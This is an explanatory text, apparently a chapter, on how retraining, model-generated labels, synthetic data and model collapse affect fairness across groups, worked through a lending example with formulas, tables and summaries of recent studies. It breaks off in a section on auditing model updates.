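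Old records are a poor guide if the underlying pattern has changed, or if earlier human decisions had already distorted it. Loan officers may have refused group B's applicants long before any model did, and the Oakland incident counts reflected where police had already been looking. Giving pre-deployment data a fixed weight would then carry the old error into every future model.

The lender can find out by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. Five such loans a month to self-employed members of group B would produce 60 outcomes from a year of lending. About 51 borrowers would repay, enough to show that the 70% repayment rate in the launch data was too low, and about nine would default.

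## What changes when models label or write the new data?

In the feedback loops described so far, a lender's model influenced which loans the lender made and how borrowers behaved, but every recorded outcome was a real repayment or default. Many teams also train on labels that an earlier model assigned, or on *synthetic data*, which are records generated by a model. A model's mistakes then directly enter its successors' training data. This makes the records that people produced before this began more valuable, though keeping them protects against some kinds of error better than others.

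### Labels from an earlier model

Suppose the lender's analysts read applications and mark each one as low or high risk. They can't read them all, so each month they label 1,000 and the current model labels another 3,000. The lender adds all 4,000 to its existing data and retrains the model.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far such a process can drift. They take any average property of the labels, such as the share of group B's applications marked high risk, and compare the model's labels with the ones people would have given. Each round adds $m$ human-labelled and $k$ model-labelled records. If each new model's labels differ from its own training data by at most $\delta$ on this measure, and $\delta$ doesn't grow with the dataset, the total bias never exceeds

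$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

With $m = 1{,}000$ and $k = 3{,}000$, the factor is 4. If $\delta$ is 2 percentage points, the model will overstate group B's high-risk share by at most 8 points, however many times the lender retrains. This limit covers only bias relative to the analysts, so any prejudice of theirs would add to it.

The bias has a limit because the unbiased human labels offset some of the bias in the model's labels. Once the training data overstate the share by 6 points, the model overstates it by 8. The next batch is one-quarter human labels and three-quarters model labels, so it overstates the share by 6 points on average. That matches the existing data, so the bias stops growing.

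Keeping old data affects only how fast the bias approaches its limit. Suppose the launch data were 4,000 human-labelled applications and every model adds the full 2 points. After ten rounds, the bias is 4.4 points if the lender trains on all the data and 7.7 if it trains on only the latest batch, but in both cases it approaches 8. To lower the limit to 4 points, the analysts would have to label half of each batch.

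### Why the likeliest label can be the wrong one to store

The size of $\delta$ depends largely on how the model picks its labels. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a dataset of photographs of female health workers, with twice as many nurses as doctors, in which nobody can tell the two apart by sight. A model that always picks the most likely label will label every new photograph "nurse". Adding 300 photographs labeled this way to 300 original ones raises the share of nurse labels from 67% to 83%. A model that samples its labels, giving the "nurse" label to a random two-thirds of the new photographs, leaves the share at 67%.

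Always answering "nurse" is a bad way to build the next training set, even though it is the most accurate way to label a single photograph. If two-thirds of the women really are nurses, it is right 67% of the time, while sampling is right 56% of the time.

The experiments produced both mild and severe amplification. In one mild case, half the images were of dogs and models labelled 80% of the new images for 90 rounds. The share they labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 points, while accuracy improved by 1.6 points because the dataset was growing. Image classifiers that fit their training data exactly tend to reproduce its proportions, much as sampling would.

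The second dataset showed people doing various activities. In activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model already labelled 90% of them as women. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when models supplied four-fifths of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. In activities where most people were men, the share labelled as men rose. With a $\delta$ of 20 points, the formula's limit on bias was too high to rule anything out.

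Taori and Hashimoto also had GPT-2 complete sentences, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words. With beam search, a method that looks for the most likely continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. That was more than the formula predicted from the first model's error, so a team can't assume that a $\delta$ measured once at launch will remain valid.

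In a further test, the researchers trained the image classifier on a random sample the size of the original dataset, and the bias grew more than when they used the whole growing pool. More data made each model match its training set more closely, which is a reason to keep old records even if a model labelled many of them.

### When applicants adapt to a model that labels its own data

In Hardt's account of retraining, people respond to the model, but the lender still observes real outcomes. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, study what happens when the model also supplies the outcomes. Applicants look at the latest model and improve their files if getting accepted wouldn't take too much effort or money. The improvements are real, so they make an applicant more likely to be qualified, but they don't guarantee it.

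One of their illustrations starts with four training records, two of them labelled qualified. Four applicants then improve their files just enough for the model to accept them. Three are truly qualified, but the model labels all four as qualified. Human labellers add two more records, one of them labelled qualified. Across all ten records, the share labelled qualified is now 70%, up from 50% at the start. The next model accepts weaker files, so later applicants need to improve less.

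Xie and Zhang prove that, under their assumptions, the acceptance rate rises every round and approaches 100% if human labels are scarce enough compared with model labels. Under further conditions, the share of truly qualified applicants falls after the first round. Sampling the labels stabilises the process here too. For example, if an applicant has a 70% chance of being qualified, the model gives them a positive label with a probability of 70%.

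The effect on fairness depends on which labelling method the lender uses for each group. Suppose groups A and B are identical, but the human labellers overrate A and underrate B.

| Labels for group A | Labels for group B | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| Model's yes-or-no decisions | Model's yes-or-no decisions | B stays behind until the model accepts everyone |
| Sampled | Sampled | Stays the same |
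| Sampled | Model's yes-or-no decisions | Shrinks, then grows once B has overtaken A |

In the last row, sampling holds A's acceptance rate steady while B's keeps climbing, so the two rates cross. In one simulation the gap was smallest at the fifth round, and Xie and Zhang suggest that a lender could stop retraining then. But the gap closes there only because inflated model labels have offset the human labellers' bias against B. The lender would have equal acceptance rates, but the labels would remain uncorrected and it couldn't update the model.

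Xie and Zhang also found that forcing equal acceptance rates at every update may not help in the long run. The constraint can keep a disadvantaged group behind on the underlying scores when that group might otherwise have overtaken the other.

### Replacing old data with generated data, or adding to it

A model that writes whole records can also leave out some kinds of record. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) use the term *model collapse* for the decline that results when models train on such records. The models lose the rare cases in the early stage, and by the late stage their output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

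Rare cases can disappear through chance alone. Suppose one loan application in 1,000 comes from a beekeeper, and a perfect model of the original data generates 1,000 new applications. There is a 37% chance that none of them comes from a beekeeper. If that happens and the lender discards the originals and trains on the generated set, beekeepers disappear permanently, because no later model will have one in its training data. A type that makes up 5 in 1,000 has less than a 1% chance of disappearing in the first round, but the risk recurs in every later round.

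Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a language model with 125 million parameters, training each generation on text generated by the previous one. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. When they kept none of the original text, they describe the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When they included a random 10% of the original text in every round, the loss was minor. They generated the text with beam search, which favours likely wording and so probably added to the narrowing.

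Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that most earlier studies had replaced old data, whereas text on the internet accumulates. For a linear regression with $d$ inputs, $T$ records per generation and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the first model's expected error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}.$$

If each generation's data replace the last, the error after $n$ generations is $n$ times the error after one. If the lender keeps the original records and every synthetic batch, it is $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots + \tfrac1{n^2}$ times the error after one, which never exceeds $\pi^2/6 \approx 1.64$ times. The error grows more slowly because the $i$-th batch makes up $1/i$ of the pool when it arrives, which cuts its noise to $1/i$ and its contribution to the squared error to $1/i^2$.

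| Training set | Error after 10 generations | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 10 times the first | 100 times | None |
| Only synthetic records, but more each time | 2.9 times | 5.2 times | None |
| Original records and all synthetic batches | 1.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.64 times |

In the middle row, the most recent model generates a new training set as large as the accumulated pool would have been. This separates the effect of keeping real records from the effect of having more data. The error grows much more slowly than under plain replacement, but it never stops growing.

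Experiments with small language models fitted this pattern. Their test loss rose when synthetic stories replaced the originals, and stayed level or fell when the researchers kept both. An all-synthetic set of the same size still made the models worse. (The original stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "real" here means only that they came first.)

Models that generate faces did less well, and their error rose slowly even with accumulation. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but no longer included details such as glasses. A model can therefore lose less common features even while its average error stays within bounds.

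Accumulation also leaves small groups with larger errors. Suppose the lender fits a separate regression with ten inputs for each group. For a group with 1,011 records per generation, the error starts at 1% of the noise variance and can reach 1.64%. For a group with 111 records, it starts at 10% and can reach 16.4%.

### What counts as model collapse?

Researchers disagree about whether model collapse is a grave threat or a remote one, partly because they define it differently. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it, and that recovery is nearly impossible. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition of model collapse yet.

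*Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions of collapse in use, following earlier work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues. Whether Gerstgrasser and colleagues' results show collapse depends on the definition. If collapse means any increase in error, accumulating data leads to it, because the error can rise by 64%. If it means that error grows without limit, accumulating data doesn't lead to it. If it means losing rare features, the face models had begun to collapse, while the language models showed no sign of it in their average loss.

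*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. It counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data, so a model can improve from one round to the next and still have collapsed. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues against using average error at all, because developers run one long sequence of models and an average over many hypothetical sequences is of little use to them. Its test is whether a single sequence is almost certain to end up some fixed distance from the truth.

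Researchers also disagree about how soon collapse would matter. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that only copies the proportions of different types in its data. If there are $N$ equally common types and each generation has $D$ records, the number of generations before only one type remains is proportional to $D\log N$. With a million records and 1,000 types, this would take millions of generations, so total collapse poses virtually no present threat in this model. But a type with only one expected record among the million still has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation. Both sides can therefore be right, because rare types can disappear almost immediately even when total collapse is far off.

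### Bias that grows while perplexity improves

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether training on generated text makes a language model more biased before it becomes visibly worse. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, evenly divided among 28 professions, and then on five rounds of synthetic biographies, with each round's text replacing the previous round's. In some runs, the model continued the opening words of real biographies, so about half of each text was new. In others, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

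The researchers also varied which model they started from each round. In one version, they kept training the same model. In the other, they went back to the initial model every round and used the previous round's model only to write the text. As a control, they repeatedly trained a model on the human biographies.

In the bias test, each model chose between a person's actual profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The gap below is the typical difference, in percentage points, between how often the model chose correctly for men and for women. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Every row starts from a gap of 13.2 points and an MMLU score of 42.1%.

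| Training text | Starting point each round | Highest gap | Final gap | Final MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | Previous model | 13.2 | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Continued biographies | Previous model | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Continued biographies | Same initial model | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Whole biographies | Previous model | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Whole biographies | Same initial model | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

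In the second row, perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 while the gap widened, and Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can grow before the usual warning signs appear. The perplexity figures support this only weakly because they come from each round's own training text, so the improvement may mean only that the synthetic biographies were becoming easier to predict.

MMLU gives better support, but only for the first round, when the gap in the second row rose from 13.2 to 15.8 points while the MMLU score hardly changed. After that, both got worse. The control is the strongest evidence that synthetic text caused the wider gaps, because its MMLU score also fell a lot but its gap stayed between 11 and 13 points.

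In the fourth row, the gap again shrinks because the model has become bad at everything. Its final MMLU score is what guessing among four options would give.

Much of the change followed existing stereotypes. In the second row's runs, the model's recognition rate was 9 points higher for female nurses than for male nurses at the start, and 43 points higher at the end. For attorneys, the advantage for men grew from 21 points to 49. Results for individual professions are noisy, however, and some gaps changed erratically. For fashion and art models, a 21-point advantage for women became a 24-point advantage for men in a single round. The study used one small model and never added the full set of original biographies back to the training data, so it can't show whether accumulation would have prevented the wider gaps.

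### Filtering that removes unusual records

A common defence is to generate more synthetic records than needed and keep only the good ones, but the filter may treat unusual records as bad ones. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations, such as banks and hospitals, that can't share their data, so each judges synthetic records by how closely they resemble its own narrow sample.

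For data that follow a bell curve, accumulation without a filter preserves most of the variety. With $n$ new records per round, the expected share of the original variance that survives in the long run is

$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 99% for 200 records and 84% for 10. Qiao and colleagues prove that this protection fails if the organisation keeps only the records closest to some target. The variance then shrinks towards zero even though the original data stay in the pool, because they become an ever smaller part of it and each filtered batch is narrower than the pool that produced it.

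In the experiments, a filter kept one of every four images that the generators produced. When the filter compared candidates only with photographs of aeroplanes, the share of images from the other nine classes quickly fell. When ten organisations held skewed samples of the same dataset, three standard filters preserved less variety after ten rounds than random choice did. On photographs of faces, the same filters preserved more variety than random choice, perhaps because faces share so much structure that even a skewed sample is a reasonable guide to the rest.

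The experiments left the original training images out of the pool, so only the proof covers the case where an organisation keeps its real data. A lender that filtered synthetic applications by comparing them with existing customers would discard the kinds of applicant it has rarely approved, adding to the problem of selective labels.

### Languages with little text

If rare cases disappear first, languages with little text online may be at particular risk. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that both these languages and communities that can't afford to collect data face this risk. Generated text can easily exceed a small body of real text. The expense of real data also pushes these communities towards synthetic data, and filters may remove authentic but uncommon usage.

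Schaeffer and colleagues' reassuring timescale is proportional to the number of records, so it would be a thousandth as long for a language with a thousandth of the text. But their formula assumes that each generation discards all earlier data.

The argument depends on whether synthetic text makes up a larger share of new writing in small languages than in large ones. Jarvis and colleagues think it will, because generating text is getting cheap everywhere, while producing real text still depends on money. They offer no measurements and acknowledge that if the shares were equal, large languages might suffer first.

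Their only new evidence is a preliminary test with GPT-2. They measured the perplexity of sentences in several languages, added generated sentences, and found that the distributions shifted and began to overlap. The shift was largest for Swedish and Polish, which have far more text online than Albanian, which they also tested. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English, and they didn't retrain it on the mixture. The test therefore doesn't show that training on synthetic text makes a model lose small languages faster, though their argument is a good reason to check.

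### What an archive of real data can and can't protect

Suppose the lender keeps its original human-labelled records but collects no more. The archive limits random errors, because these partly cancel and each new batch carries less weight, which is why the regression error levels off. A consistent push in one direction doesn't cancel. If every model adds 2 points of bias and every batch is as large as the original one, the total after $n$ rounds is

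$$2\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{n+1}\right).$$

That is 6 points after ten rounds and 10 after a hundred, and it keeps rising. Discarding the archive would be much worse, at 22 points after ten rounds.

The lender can do better by giving the archive a fixed share of the training weight, as with the pre-deployment records in Hardt's model. If the original labels carry a quarter of the weight, the bias stays within 8 points, the same limit as when analysts label a quarter of every new batch. If real records always carry a tenth of the weight, the training data also keeps at least a tenth of their original variance, however little the synthetic records vary.

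But an archive can only keep the model close to what people recorded at the time. If analysts underrated group B, their old labels still contain that error, and the archive has no data on loan products that appeared later. For those problems, the lender needs new records from people and a way to distinguish them from a model's output. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers started watermarking their system's translations because they feared the system would end up training on them. A lender can store the source of each label when it creates the record, which is far easier than working it out later.

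## Which methods use old data while protecting smaller groups?

A lender can keep a longer loan history for a small group than for a large one, give that group's records more weight, correct the model's scores group by group, or collect outcomes missing from its files. Nearly all of these methods require the lender to know which group each person belongs to, at least during training. They also have to work with a small group's noisy data.

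### A longer history for the smaller group

The lender that makes 2,500 loans a month to group A and 100 to group B can use a different window for each group. The best windows were about three months for A and nine months for B. If the groups apply in the same proportions as they borrow, B makes up 3.8% of current applicants.

| Training set | Loans to A | Loans to B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
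| Three months for both | 7,500 | 300 | 3.8% |
| Nine months for both | 22,500 | 900 | 3.8% |
| Three months for A, nine for B | 7,500 | 900 | 10.7% |

When each group has its own window, B's share of the training set is almost three times its share of applicants. If the lender estimates each group's default rate separately, both error bounds are now close to their lowest values.

A model that fits one pattern to everybody now fits a pattern closer to B's. In the job-length example, where the correct slopes are 2 for A and 0 for B, the fitted slope moves from 1.92 to 1.79. This reduces B's error slightly but increases A's from 0.08 to 0.21. If the lender doesn't want this, it can weight each of B's 900 loans by one-third. B then has its original 3.8% of the influence, but depends less on chance because it is represented by three times as many loans.

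Unequal windows also make B's loans three months older than A's on average, so a change that affected both groups can look like a difference between them. Suppose a recession ended three months ago and default rates fell by 5 percentage points in both groups. All of A's loans date from after the fall, but two-thirds of B's date from before it, so the estimate of B's default rate is 3.3 points too high. The lender could measure the fall using A's older loans and subtract it from the default rate of B's older loans, provided the fall was about the same size in both groups.

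The lender also has to notice when B's longer history has gone out of date. With the same settings and two years of stable history, ADWIN would detect a ten-point jump in A's default rate within about two weeks but would take about a year to detect one in B's. Monitoring both groups together doesn't help, because a ten-point jump in B moves the overall rate by only 0.4 points. Approval rates are easier to watch because they don't depend on outcomes. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes how to compare them between groups as decisions arrive.

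### Replay balanced by group

Developers who use replay to update a neural network often keep only a small store of old records. If they choose these at random, each group's share of the store will roughly match its share of the data. Das and colleagues found this in their deepfake detectors. For this lender, a random sample of 1,000 loans would include about 38 from B.

Reserving places for each group in the stored data keeps smaller groups from being left out. Park, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting*, stored 32 records per group. When they varied the number from 16 to 128 on images of handwritten digits, storing more records improved both accuracy and fairness.

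In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) balance the stored data by outcome as well as group, keeping equal numbers of examples from every combination of the two. If most of the stored loans to group B were defaults, replaying them would teach the model to associate group B with default. After the last update, their method retrains only the network's final layer on the balanced data. They report that this always reduced bias, with at most a slight loss of accuracy.

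In the same experiments, when the first dataset was biased and the second wasn't, methods that preserved more of the network's earlier knowledge generally also kept more of the bias.

A balanced store can still produce uneven replay. *Beyond Class Marginals* (2026) considers a store with 200 classes, where each training step replays eight examples. Each class should come up about once every 25 steps, but with random draws, one class went 263 steps without appearing. Shuffling the classes and going through all of them before reshuffling cut the longest gap to 49 steps. The paper deals with classes rather than groups of people, but a lender with many small groups could have the same problem.

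Park and colleagues recommend choosing which records to store at random within each group, because later updates use the stored records to measure how well the model serves that group. They also tried storing the records that matter most for fairness, using a set of biographies from which the model had to identify each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.7%, and the demographic-parity gap between men and women didn't change.

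### Weighting by age and group together

Weights can do the same job as separate windows, but more gradually. Let a loan to group $g$ that is $j$ months old have weight

$$c_g\,\gamma_g^{\,j}.$$

$\gamma_g$ sets how quickly group $g$'s records lose weight as they age, and $c_g$ sets the group's overall influence. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B gives the same noise as windows of three and nine months. With $c_A = 1$, A's total weight is $2{,}500/(1-0.5) = 5{,}000$, and B's total depends on $c_B$.

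| $c_B$ | B's total weight | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 200 | 3.8%, as among applicants |
| 1 | 500 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 50% |

Multiplying all of B's weights by the same number adds no information, so B's own data are equally noisy in every row. But at $c_B = 10$, one new default in B moves the model as much as ten in A, even if that default was bad luck.

Yang and Meliou try to avoid amplifying such accidents in *Non-Invasive Fairness in Learning through the Lens of Data Drift* (2023). For each combination of group and outcome, their ConFair method finds the region where most of the records lie and raises the weights of only the records inside it. ConFair improved fairness on seven real datasets. But the "drift" in their title is a difference between groups at one time, so the tests don't show how these weights would interact with the age of the data. They also warn that balancing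 a model by gender can unbalance it by race.

Another option is to add records for underrepresented groups. *Continuous Fair SMOTE* (2025) does this as data arrive, without requiring information about which group the model disadvantages or by how much. SMOTE methods usually create new records by blending existing ones. The new records add no information about kinds of borrower that are missing from the lender's files.

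### Separate models and separate corrections

When two groups follow very different patterns, no set of weights will make one simple model fit both. The lender could train a separate model for each group, each with its own training window. But nine months of loans to B, at a default rate of 15%, contain only about 135 defaults, which isn't much for a model with many inputs.

Yang and Meliou's second method, DiffFair, trains a model for each group but scores each applicant with the model whose training records the applicant most resembles. The lender therefore needs to know people's groups for training but not for decisions, and someone who doesn't fit their own group's pattern can get a better prediction from another group's model. DiffFair did better than ConFair when the groups' patterns differed greatly. It can fail when a group is very small or nearly all its outcomes are the same. For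 example, if 90% of a group's records are negative, a model that refuses everyone is 90% accurate on those records.

A less demanding option is to keep one model and correct its probabilities for each group, which avoids the problem in the surgical example, where a correction that suited men made predictions worse for women. The difficulty is again noise. Suppose loans to A defaulted 1 point more often than predicted last month, and loans to B 6 points more often. With only 100 loans, B's figure has a standard error $s$ of about 3.6 points, so the lender shouldn't take it at face value. It can start from A's correction and move part of the way towards B's observed figure. If B's true correction typically differs from A's by about 2 points, the best fraction is

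$$\frac{2^2}{2^2 + s^2}.$$

That is 24% for one month of loans, which gives B a correction of 2.2 points. If nine months of loans showed the same 6-point error, $s$ would fall to 1.2 and the correction would be 4.7 points. Old loans can therefore help correct a model even if the lender no longer trains it on them.

In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, John (2025) tested group corrections on simulated loans from 2015 to 2024, retraining each year on all earlier years. The corrections, which included separate cut-offs for each group, reduced the average demographic-parity gap by 2.6 points (95% interval 1.6 to 3.5) without changing AUC. Loan decisions could still have become less accurate, because AUC measures only how well the model ranks applicants, and moving a cut-off doesn't affect the ranking.

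Park and colleagues added a correction of this general kind to their own method. On a survey of drug use, it cut the demographic-parity gap between men and women from 4.3 points to 2.1 without reducing accuracy. On the biographies, the gap fell only from 2.2 points to 1.6, while accuracy dropped from 81% to 72%. Separate cut-offs can also give two people with identical files different decisions, which some laws restrict.

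### Fairness constraints during retraining

A team can instead build fairness into the retraining. In the workshop paper *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues (2026) show what happens when a team pursues only accuracy or only fairness. They simulated 2,000 loan applications with two inputs, income and age. At first the two were unrelated and the correct decision depended on income alone, so a simple model was perfectly accurate and approved similar shares of older and younger applicants. Then they changed the data so that younger people tended to earn more and the correct decision also depended on age. The table shows three models tested on the changed data.

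| Model | Accuracy | Approved, 40 and over | Approved, under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 36.1% | 72.3% |
| Retrained for accuracy | 100% | 25.3% | 78.6% |
| Refitted for equal approval | 71.8% | 45.4% | 43.7% |

Retraining on the new data restored accuracy but widened the gap in approval rates from 36 points to 53. Refitting the model to equalize approval rates almost closed the gap, but the refitted model got more than a quarter of decisions wrong.

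The trade-off may be less severe than the third model suggests. The researchers searched for the smallest gap while allowing accuracy to fall by up to 30%, so the search did little to preserve accuracy, and they didn't test a compromise. The retrained model also has no equal-opportunity gap, because it approves everyone labelled "approve". If those labels record whether people repaid, its gap in approval rates reflects a difference in risk, but if they record past decisions that penalised age, a perfectly accurate model repeats that discrimination.

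The method that Park and colleagues propose, called FSW, pursues accuracy and fairness together. It estimates how training on each new record would affect the loss of each group $G$ in the store:

$$\text{new loss} \approx \text{old loss} - \eta\, g_G \cdot g_i.$$

Here $g_i$ and $g_G$ are the gradients of the loss on the record and on the group, which give the direction of parameter change that increases each loss, and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative and learning from the record makes predictions worse for the group. FSW then gives every new record a weight between 0 and 1. It chooses these weights to minimise the differences between the groups' losses plus a multiple of the average loss on the new classes. Almost all the weights are exactly 0 or 1, so in practice the method protects groups in the old data by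 leaving out some of the new data.

| Data and groups | Accuracy without FSW | With FSW | Gap without FSW | With FSW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of clothing, by type | 81.0% | 82.4% | 9.2 points | 3.9 points |
| Drug-use survey, by gender | 40.2% | 40.6% | 8.0 points | 7.7 points |
| Biographies, by gender | 80.6% | 80.8% | 7.3 points | 7.2 points |

The gap is the average difference in error rates between types of clothing in the first row, and between men and women with the same true label in the other rows. FSW worked well when the groups were types of clothing, but when they were men and women, its gains were within the margin of error. Most of the protection for men and women came from other parts of the procedure, such as the reserved storage.

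On the drug-use survey, a model trained on all the data at once reached 44.2% accuracy, higher than FSW, but had a gap of 17.9 points. Keeping all the data therefore didn't ensure fairness, though these figures are imprecise because the survey had only 1,300 records. Each update in these experiments added new classes rather than data from later dates, so the old data never became outdated.

A constraint on one measure can also worsen another. In the invented lending table, after layoffs cut B's repayment rate to 50%, the updated model approved 72% of A's applicants and 49.5% of B's. To equalise the approval rates, the lender would have to approve 225 more of B's 1,000 applicants. If 75 of them repaid, the other 150 would default.

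| | Before the constraint | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates, A and B | 72% and 49.5% | 72% and 72% |
| True-positive rates, A and B | 85% and 82% | 85% and 97% |
| Share of B's approved borrowers who repay | 83% | 67% |

The demographic-parity gap disappears, but the equal-opportunity gap grows from 3 points to 12, now to A's disadvantage, and a third of B's approved borrowers default. The layoffs had already lowered the share of them who repay from 88% to 83%, with no change to the model. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* shows that this share depends on the group's overall repayment rate, so a lender that chose its cut-offs to equalise the share between groups would have to keep revising them.

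### Adjusting the inputs to a fixed model

Sometimes a team can't retrain the deployed model, perhaps because a supplier owns it. *AdapFair* (Huang, Tang and Chang, 2024) adds a second, smaller model that alters each person's inputs before they reach the deployed model. The deployed model keeps what it learned from old data, and the team has to train only the smaller one on recent records.

The smaller model is trained to keep the final predictions accurate while making the distribution of scores the same in both groups. The Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, measures the difference between them. Every alteration is reversible, which limits how much information the smaller model can destroy. One version applies a different alteration to each group, so it requires each person's group label when the model is in use. Another applies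 the same alteration to everyone and requires group labels only for training.

Huang and colleagues tested the group-specific version on photographs of skin disease, with a large image classifier that was 74.9% accurate on its own.

| Groups compared | Demographic-parity gap before | After | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 17.1 points | 4.7 points | 74.8% |
| Sex | 11.7 points | 6.2 points | 75.9% |
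| Age | 31.0 points | 3.5 points | 66.0% |

Accuracy barely fell for skin tone but fell by almost 9 points for age. If the disease really is more common at some ages, demographic parity is the wrong target, because equal rates of positive predictions across ages will mean missed cases or false alarms.

The method also needs access that a supplier might not give, because the deployed model has to output how its score would change with each input, as well as the score itself. A lender would also have to explain decisions based on an altered income. To imitate drift, Huang and colleagues applied a model trained on data from people in Michigan to people in Alabama, and a model trained on data from men to women. Their method kept gaps small with little loss of accuracy, but the tests didn't follow one population over time.

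### Collecting outcomes for people the model would refuse

None of these methods can supply repayment outcomes for applicants the lender has always refused. Reject inference can only estimate them, for example by extrapolation, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) mentions. To check the estimates, the lender has to approve some of these applicants. The random approvals suggested for group B's self-employed applicants would allow this check, but a lender will want to limit its losses on them.

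*Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) sets the limit in advance. Its procedure divides applicants into familiar kinds, for which the lender has seen enough outcomes, and unfamiliar ones. It approves familiar applicants using a model trained to keep defaults below a set share, then approves a limited number of unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar kind becomes familiar once the lender has seen enough of its outcomes.

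Suppose the lender wants no more than 15% of its approved borrowers to default. It approves 1,000 familiar applicants, with at most 7.5% expected to default, and makes 75 exploratory loans. Even if all 75 exploratory borrowers default, the expected total is at most 150 defaults among 1,075 loans, or 14%. If a default costs 500 dollars and a repaid loan earns 200, the exploratory loans lose at most 37,500 dollars. They break even if about 71% of the borrowers repay. At the 85% repayment rate of the self-employed applicants, they would earn about 7,000 dollars.

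The researchers tested the procedure over 40 rounds with those costs and the 15% limit. They used census-style records of Californians and treated an income above $50,000 as a sign that a person would repay. About 7% of the people were Black and the rest were white.

| Method | Revenue per round (dollars) | Approved people who would default | True-positive-rate gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explores, no fairness rule | 71,500 | 15% | 8 points |
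| Explores, with fairness rules | 74,100 | 15% | 6 points |
| Never explores, with a fairness rule | 71,100 | 14% | 11 points |
| Trained with everyone's outcomes (impossible in practice) | 75,700 | 14% | 12 points |

Exploration seems to have narrowed the gap without reducing revenue, though the margins of error are larger than most of the differences. An earlier method had a gap of 2 points but lost 17,200 dollars a round, mainly because it approved too many bad risks in the first rounds. On a much smaller German credit dataset, exploring with both fairness rules did no better than never exploring. Revenue was about 8,800 dollars in one case and 8,700 in the other, and the gap between men and women was 6 points in both.

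The researchers split each dataset at random, so repayment patterns never changed between rounds. Real repayment patterns do change, but the procedure can't respond because it keeps treating a kind of applicant as familiar however old the evidence is. A lender could give older data less weight in the counts, so that it would occasionally make exploratory loans again to kinds of applicants it hasn't lent to for years. Defaults on these loans would hurt borrowers as well as the lender, because they would damage the borrowers' credit records.

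## How can an update be checked for fairness, and what do laws require?

Running the old and updated models on the same new cases separates the effect of an update from drift, but the comparison can still miss a real change for a small group or suggest one that didn't happen. Most laws that apply to updates concern when an organisation must check its model, and some also require it to delete data that a later check would need.

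### Running both models on the same people

Suppose the lender runs both models on the applications of 500 recent borrowers from group B who repaid their loans and whose data it did not use in training.

| | Updated model approves | Updated model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model approves | 400 | 20 |
| Old model refuses | 45 | 35 |

The true-positive rate rises from 84% to 89%. The models agree on 435 borrowers, so the 5-point change depends only on the other 65, and its standard error is about 1.6 points. If the lender had tested each model on a separate group of 500 borrowers, the standard error would have been 2.2 points.

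The lender then does the same for group A and reports both groups' rates as well as the gap. Ceross and Zhu show why the gap alone isn't enough. They used census records from 29 US states and models that predict employment. When every record counted equally, regular updates narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.7 points on average. When each record counted for the number of people it represented, the same updates widened the gap by 0.5 points. The false-positive rate for Black people rose under both methods.

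The test cases must not be used for training or for deciding whether to update, and a small group has little data to spare for testing. If the lender reserved half of B's 100 monthly loans for testing, B's best training window would lengthen from 8.5 months to 10.8, and the bound on B's error would rise from 2.6 points to 3.2. The lender could add the reserved loans to the training data after the audit.

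A lender can test an update on the next period's loans or on a fixed set held back at launch. The next period's loans show how the model performs on current borrowers. With a fixed set, the borrowers stay the same, so any change in the results comes from the model. But a fixed set becomes outdated, and a model trained on the full history may score better on it simply because that model fits the past better. The lender should therefore report the two results separately, as Bilionis and colleagues did in their diabetes study. An average could hide that an update helped current borrowers but made the model worse on older kinds of case.

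### Why an audit can underestimate a change

Ceross and Zhu measure the effect of a series of updates by comparing the sizes of the two models' gaps in each period:

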